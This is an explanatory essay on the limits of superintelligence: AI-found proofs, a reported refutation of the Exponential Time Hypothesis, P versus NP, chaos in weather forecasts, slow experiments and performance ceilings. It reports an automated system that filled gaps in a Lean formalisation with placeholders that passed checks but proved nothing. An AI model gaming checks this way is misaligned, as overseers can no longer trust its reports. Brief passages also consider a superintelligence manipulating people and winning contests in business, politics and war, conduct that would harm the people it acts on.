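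Tao also expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. People could then fail to understand many truths that are within their abilities because nobody has time to study them. Lack of time may be a more common limit than cognitive closure.

### The case for keeping human expertise

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that governments and universities should still train mathematicians even if machines can find and check proofs, because "a proof is a product" while understanding is a capacity that people acquire only through years of supervised practice. Libraries could store a video of every surgical operation ever performed, but nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching them. A country that let its mathematicians disappear would need years to train new ones, and Park thinks the United States has already begun to reduce its supply. Harvard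 cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026.

Park gives several examples of what experts contribute. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified, simplified and improved the argument, which let others build on it. When one team had an automated system translate the disproof into the proof-checking software Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing, and only someone who knew enough mathematics could notice. In an earlier case, researchers analyzed a small neural network that had learned a form of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. The network was turning addition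 into rotation around a circle, which the researchers could see only because they already knew the relevant mathematics.

These examples support keeping experts now, but they are weaker evidence for keeping them once machines are better at every one of these jobs. The checks on the Riemann proof were already largely automatic, and Rubinstein ran his with an AI coding tool. Better checking software can also catch placeholders. Park accepts that no community of mathematicians would make humanity equal to a superintelligence. The need for people to judge whether a formal statement means what they intended is likely to last longer, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is no use to them. Park therefore proposes that AI systems doing important reasoning should have to state their crucial claims in a form that independent programs and experts can check. This would help even if the reasoning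 were too long for anyone to follow, provided people could still understand the claims.

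## Which problems would become solvable and which would not

Problems are hard for different reasons. Some need an idea that nobody has had. Others need more calculation than any computer could do, measurements finer than any instrument can make, or facts that nobody has collected. On a few tasks, people already do nearly as well as anyone could. A better mind would help with some of these obstacles much more than others. Experts can misjudge which obstacle they face, as computer scientists learned in October 2026.

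### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host is deciding which of 100 people to invite to a party and has a long list of demands, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Each demand names three options, and a guest list meets the demand if it satisfies at least one of them. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some guest list meets every demand. Each yes-or-no choice is called a variable, each demand is a clause, and the whole list of demands is a formula.

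The obvious method is exhaustive search, which tries every combination. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster method from 1985, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives the record as of August 2026. The table shows roughly how many steps each method needs in the worst case, leaving out the extra time for longer lists of clauses.

| Method | Growth with *n* variables | 100 variables | 200 variables |
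|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer (1985) | 1.618ⁿ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Record in August 2026 | 1.307ⁿ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10²³ |

All three methods take exponential time, which means that each additional variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Researchers have brought the factor down from 2 to about 1.307. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that it can't fall all the way to 1. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some number *c* greater than 0 such that every method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case.

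The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, found by AI. For any factor above 1, even 1.000001, a subexponential algorithm eventually beats a method with that factor once the number of variables is large enough. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

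*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction after *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which makes the algorithm subexponential, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to run faster than exhaustive search.

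Researchers had been missing an idea. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after producing 14 million tokens of text, or perhaps ten million words. Human specialists already had the same tools and 27 years to find it. People could evidently understand the idea once they had it, since Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. Kintali's begins with sparsification, a technique that Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves had helped develop for breaking a formula into others with few clauses.

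The result also changes how much we should infer from people's failure to solve a problem. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) presents a note Bill Gasarch wrote two years earlier about why people believe certain problems are hard. For each problem, his first reason was that many people had looked for a fast method and not found one, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had similar evidence behind it, and that evidence was misleading. Other problems that look impossible may also need only a new idea, though a single reversal doesn't tell us how many.

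### Why P versus NP remains open

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a proposed guest list can be checked against each demand in turn. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

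3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that one can translate every problem in NP into it. A polynomial method for 3-SAT would therefore show that P equals NP. A method that took *n*³ steps, for example, would need only a million for 100 variables. The new algorithm is far slower than any polynomial method, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that P and NP differ, but they may still differ without it.

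The new algorithm doesn't even speed up every other problem in NP, because translation can make a problem much larger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, or 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 cities. A simple translation into 3-SAT needs a variable for each city at each position in the route, or 10,000 variables for 100 cities. Even a 3-SAT method that took only 2^(*n*/10) steps for *n* variables would then need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Fortnow explains that a subexponential method for all of NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT than the one OpenAI found.

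Computer scientists had also proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast method", including one about finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. These theorems are no longer evidence that the problems are hard, but the problems may still be hard.

Most experts still believe that P and NP differ. Gasarch's main reason is that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for all the other problems in NP, which seems too good to be true. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that he did not foresee AI finding proofs within five years, so his forecast deserves only moderate weight.

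If P and NP differ, a superintelligence could prove it, but it still couldn't find an algorithm that quickly solves every case of the hardest problems in NP. Mathematicians have already proved such limits for some other problems. For example, in a version of chess played on boards of any size, any method of working out who wins from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Typical cases and worst cases

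All of these results concern the worst case, but people mostly need to solve cases that come up in practice. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT and similar problems to check computer chips, with formulas that may have a million variables. Their programs mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows from it.
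2. It continues guessing until it finds a solution or a contradiction.
3. If it finds a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.
4. It goes back to an earlier guess and continues with the longer list of clauses.

This can still take exponential time on some formulas. But real chips are made of parts that interact mainly with their neighbours, so one contradiction often rules out a huge number of combinations. Fortnow expects the new algorithm will never beat these programs.

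Sometimes one feature of a problem is nearly enough to determine the answer. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 600 clauses chosen at random. A given setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 600 with probability (7/8)⁶⁰⁰. Multiplying this by the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings gives an average of about 0.00002 solutions per formula. Someone who always answered "no solution" without reading the formula would be wrong less than once in 49,000 times. With only 200 random clauses, a solution almost always exists. The difficult random formulas fall in between, at about 430 clauses.

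Someone could easily defeat the rule by choosing a setting first and then writing 600 clauses that it satisfies, so that the answer "no solution" would be wrong every time. A mind that recognises patterns can therefore be right about nearly every case it meets and still fail on cases that an opponent has designed. Cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard in almost every case.

Graph isomorphism is another problem whose worst case is very different from its typical case. The problem is to determine whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. In 2015 László Babai found a method that is much faster in the worst case than any earlier one. But *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) reports Babai's view that it can't compete with existing programs, which almost always solve the problem extremely well.

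A superintelligence could be very useful in this area even if P and NP differ. It might find helpful structure in many more kinds of problem, as AlphaFold did with the shapes of natural proteins. Fortnow already finds it hard to name a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still requires P to equal NP. That may be too optimistic, because finding a delivery company a good route is easier than proving that no better one exists, although the company rarely needs the proof.

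### The 4,000-problem run

OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics papers on 6 October 2026 gives a rough idea of how many open problems need only ideas within reach of current AI. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

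Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists solutions to some famous problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast method can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. The model also found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers and proved that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. Fortnow thought that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades, but that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

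The figure of 9 per cent overstates the share of problems solved, because some of the 372 results only make substantial progress. The figure also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. A list with more obscure questions, which few people had tried to answer, would probably have given a higher figure than a list of the most famous ones.

However, the figure probably underestimates what AI could solve, because three hours is very little time for a problem that has been open for decades. If every attempt had the same 9.3 per cent chance of success on each unsolved problem, ten attempts would yield results on about 62 per cent of the problems. The real figure would be lower, since the problems left after the first attempt would be harder. OpenAI could measure this by repeating the run with ten and then a hundred times as much computing. If the number of results kept rising steadily, that would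 suggest that more or better thinking could solve most of the remaining problems. If it levelled off early, many of them might require ideas the model can't produce, or have no proof at all.

Later events suggest that 9 per cent was not an upper limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted within three weeks, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November.

### Chaos and weather forecasts

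Some questions stay hard even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when they reach a certain size. Making the initial measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

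Measurements *k* times finer add 2 × log₂ *k* days, so measurements a thousand times finer add about 20 days and measurements a million times finer add about 40. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this logarithmic return to argue that even unlimited intelligence would be poor at some kinds of prediction. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and motion of an atom.

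In the real atmosphere, halving the errors may extend forecasts even less, because smaller errors grow faster. A thunderstorm can develop in an hour, while a large weather system changes over days. An error that affects only a single cloud may therefore double quickly, then spread to larger and larger systems. If the first halving adds two days to the forecast, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, then all the halvings together would add less than four days.

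| Measurements finer by a factor of | Extra days if all errors double every two days | Extra days if smaller errors double faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | Just under 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | Just under 4 |

The second column of extra days describes an imaginary atmosphere, but physics-based simulations behave similarly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the smallest errors in such simulations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which they call the real butterfly effect. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that reducing starting errors to a tenth of their current size extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

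Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the traditional limit of about two weeks on weather prediction. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to reproduce the weather of 2020. For each of 732 starting times, they compared the forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

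Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions. The adjustments also seem to partly cancel out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent. GraphCast may also be a poor guide to the limit, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in the AI weather models they tested. Tiny errors in those models grew at the same steady rate as larger ones.

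Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this defect helps explain why AI forecasts are so good. The models learn from data that leave out the smallest and fastest features of the weather, so they pick up the average influence of those features on large weather systems but not their rapidly growing errors. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, models trained only on the large, slow features forecast them about seven times more accurately than models trained on everything. A better mind can therefore improve its forecasts by knowing which details to ignore, even if it can't measure them any better.

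AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. If errors doubled every two days, cutting them by about 29 per cent would gain a day. An extra day matters a great deal to a city that has to evacuate. The improvement also shows that the earlier forecasts had not reached the limit set by chaos. But we can't infer that each new model will add another day, because each further day would require another cut of about 29 per cent, which would be at least as hard to achieve as the last.

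Chaos limits only some kinds of prediction. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is fairly predictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than people do. They add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

They also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to predict and therefore harder to manipulate. This is a weaker argument, because controlling something doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and correcting each small movement. Similarly, a skilled manipulator can watch how a person reacts and adjust. A superintelligence would be limited mainly where it could not observe often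 enough or had no way to intervene. It could probably do little to steer a hurricane, for example.

### Missing data and slow experiments

Kelly uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the cells being studied. He says that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

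Kelly expects simulations to help only partly. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and scientists then have to check against reality whether the omission matters. He still accepts that AI will speed up discovery considerably.

His basic point is correct. Suppose someone is trying to find which five of 100 coins control the light. They know the odd-number rule but have records of only 20 tosses. Of the 75 million possible groups of five, about 72 wrong ones would fit all 20 tosses by chance. No amount of thought could show which group was right, because the records fit all of them equally well.

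But existing data often support conclusions that nobody has drawn. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. He learned from one set that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and from the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, have unusually thick blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A mind that had read and remembered every medical paper might find many such connections, though doctors would still need trials to confirm them.

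Physics also has counterexamples to Kelly's remark about colliders. In 1915 Albert Einstein used a new theory of gravity to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years. He did not need a new measurement of the planet. But physicists today have several theories that combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and they have not been able to choose between them by thinking alone.

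A better mind could also choose better experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe, each test takes a month, and mixing the compounds doesn't change their effects. A researcher who tested them one at a time could need 83 years. A better plan takes one month:

1. Number the compounds from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, with ten digits that are each 0 or 1.
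2. Prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on.
3. Test all ten mixtures at the same time.
4. Write 1 for each mixture that kills the microbe and 0 for each that doesn't. The ten digits are the number of the right compound.

The better plan saves almost all of the time, but no plan can take less than a month if each test takes a month. Researchers testing whether a drug extends life face a similar limit, since they may have to wait ten years or more to see who survives.

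Medical researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring something, such as blood pressure, that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. This is risky unless they know that the early measurement predicts that outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A large trial found in 1989 that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. A superintelligence might be better at choosing early measurements, but it would still need some slow trials to check its choices.

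More intelligence should help a lot in sciences where experiments are quick and cheap, or where researchers can run many at once, as in software and much of chemistry. It will help much less where a single unavoidable experiment takes decades.

### Performance ceilings and chess without a queen

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might have little room to outperform people. A task may be so hard that nobody can do it well, as with long-range weather forecasts, or so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. For example, a person can always find a whole number from 1 to 1,000 with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. No mind can guarantee finding it with nine, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

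Engineering has similar limits. A heat engine that takes in heat at 1,900 kelvins and releases it at 300 can turn at most 84 per cent of the heat into work, however clever its design. The best gas power stations, which run at about these temperatures, convert about 64 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. At the same temperatures, a superintelligence could get at most about 31 per cent more electricity from the same fuel. It might gain more by choosing another source of energy.

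The ceiling in a contest also depends on where each side starts. On the chess rating scale, AlphaZero is rated roughly 3,500 and a strong grandmaster 2,500. A player rated 400 higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points in their games, so the grandmaster should score about 0.3 per cent of the available points against AlphaZero.

Suppose AlphaZero starts without its queen. By one rough estimate, a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so losing it should lower AlphaZero's playing strength by about 1,800 points, to 1,700. The grandmaster should then score about 99 per cent, so a machine far better than any person at chess would lose almost every game because of a bad starting position.

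The estimate may exaggerate the effect of losing the queen, since nobody knows whether losing nine pawns takes away nine times as many points as losing one. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, so its evaluations assume an opponent who makes very few mistakes. Without a queen it would rate nearly every move as losing, and its ratings would do little to favor the moves that are hardest for a person to answer. Programmers have since trained other programs specifically to play without a queen. These programs avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, and they have beaten strong human players in fast games.

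In chess, a perfect opponent would almost certainly beat any player who started without a queen. A better player can recover from a bad start against human opponents only if those opponents make enough mistakes, and people make more mistakes when they have less time and more options. Such recoveries are almost impossible in noughts and crosses and sometimes possible in chess. In Go, which has far more possible moves than chess, top programs can give leading professionals two extra stones at the start and still win games.

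Business, politics and war offer more options than Go, and nobody makes close to the best possible choices in them. A superintelligence that started with little money and few allies could probably overcome a larger disadvantage in these contests than in chess. It is unclear how much larger, because they have no rating scale and their participants can change the rules.
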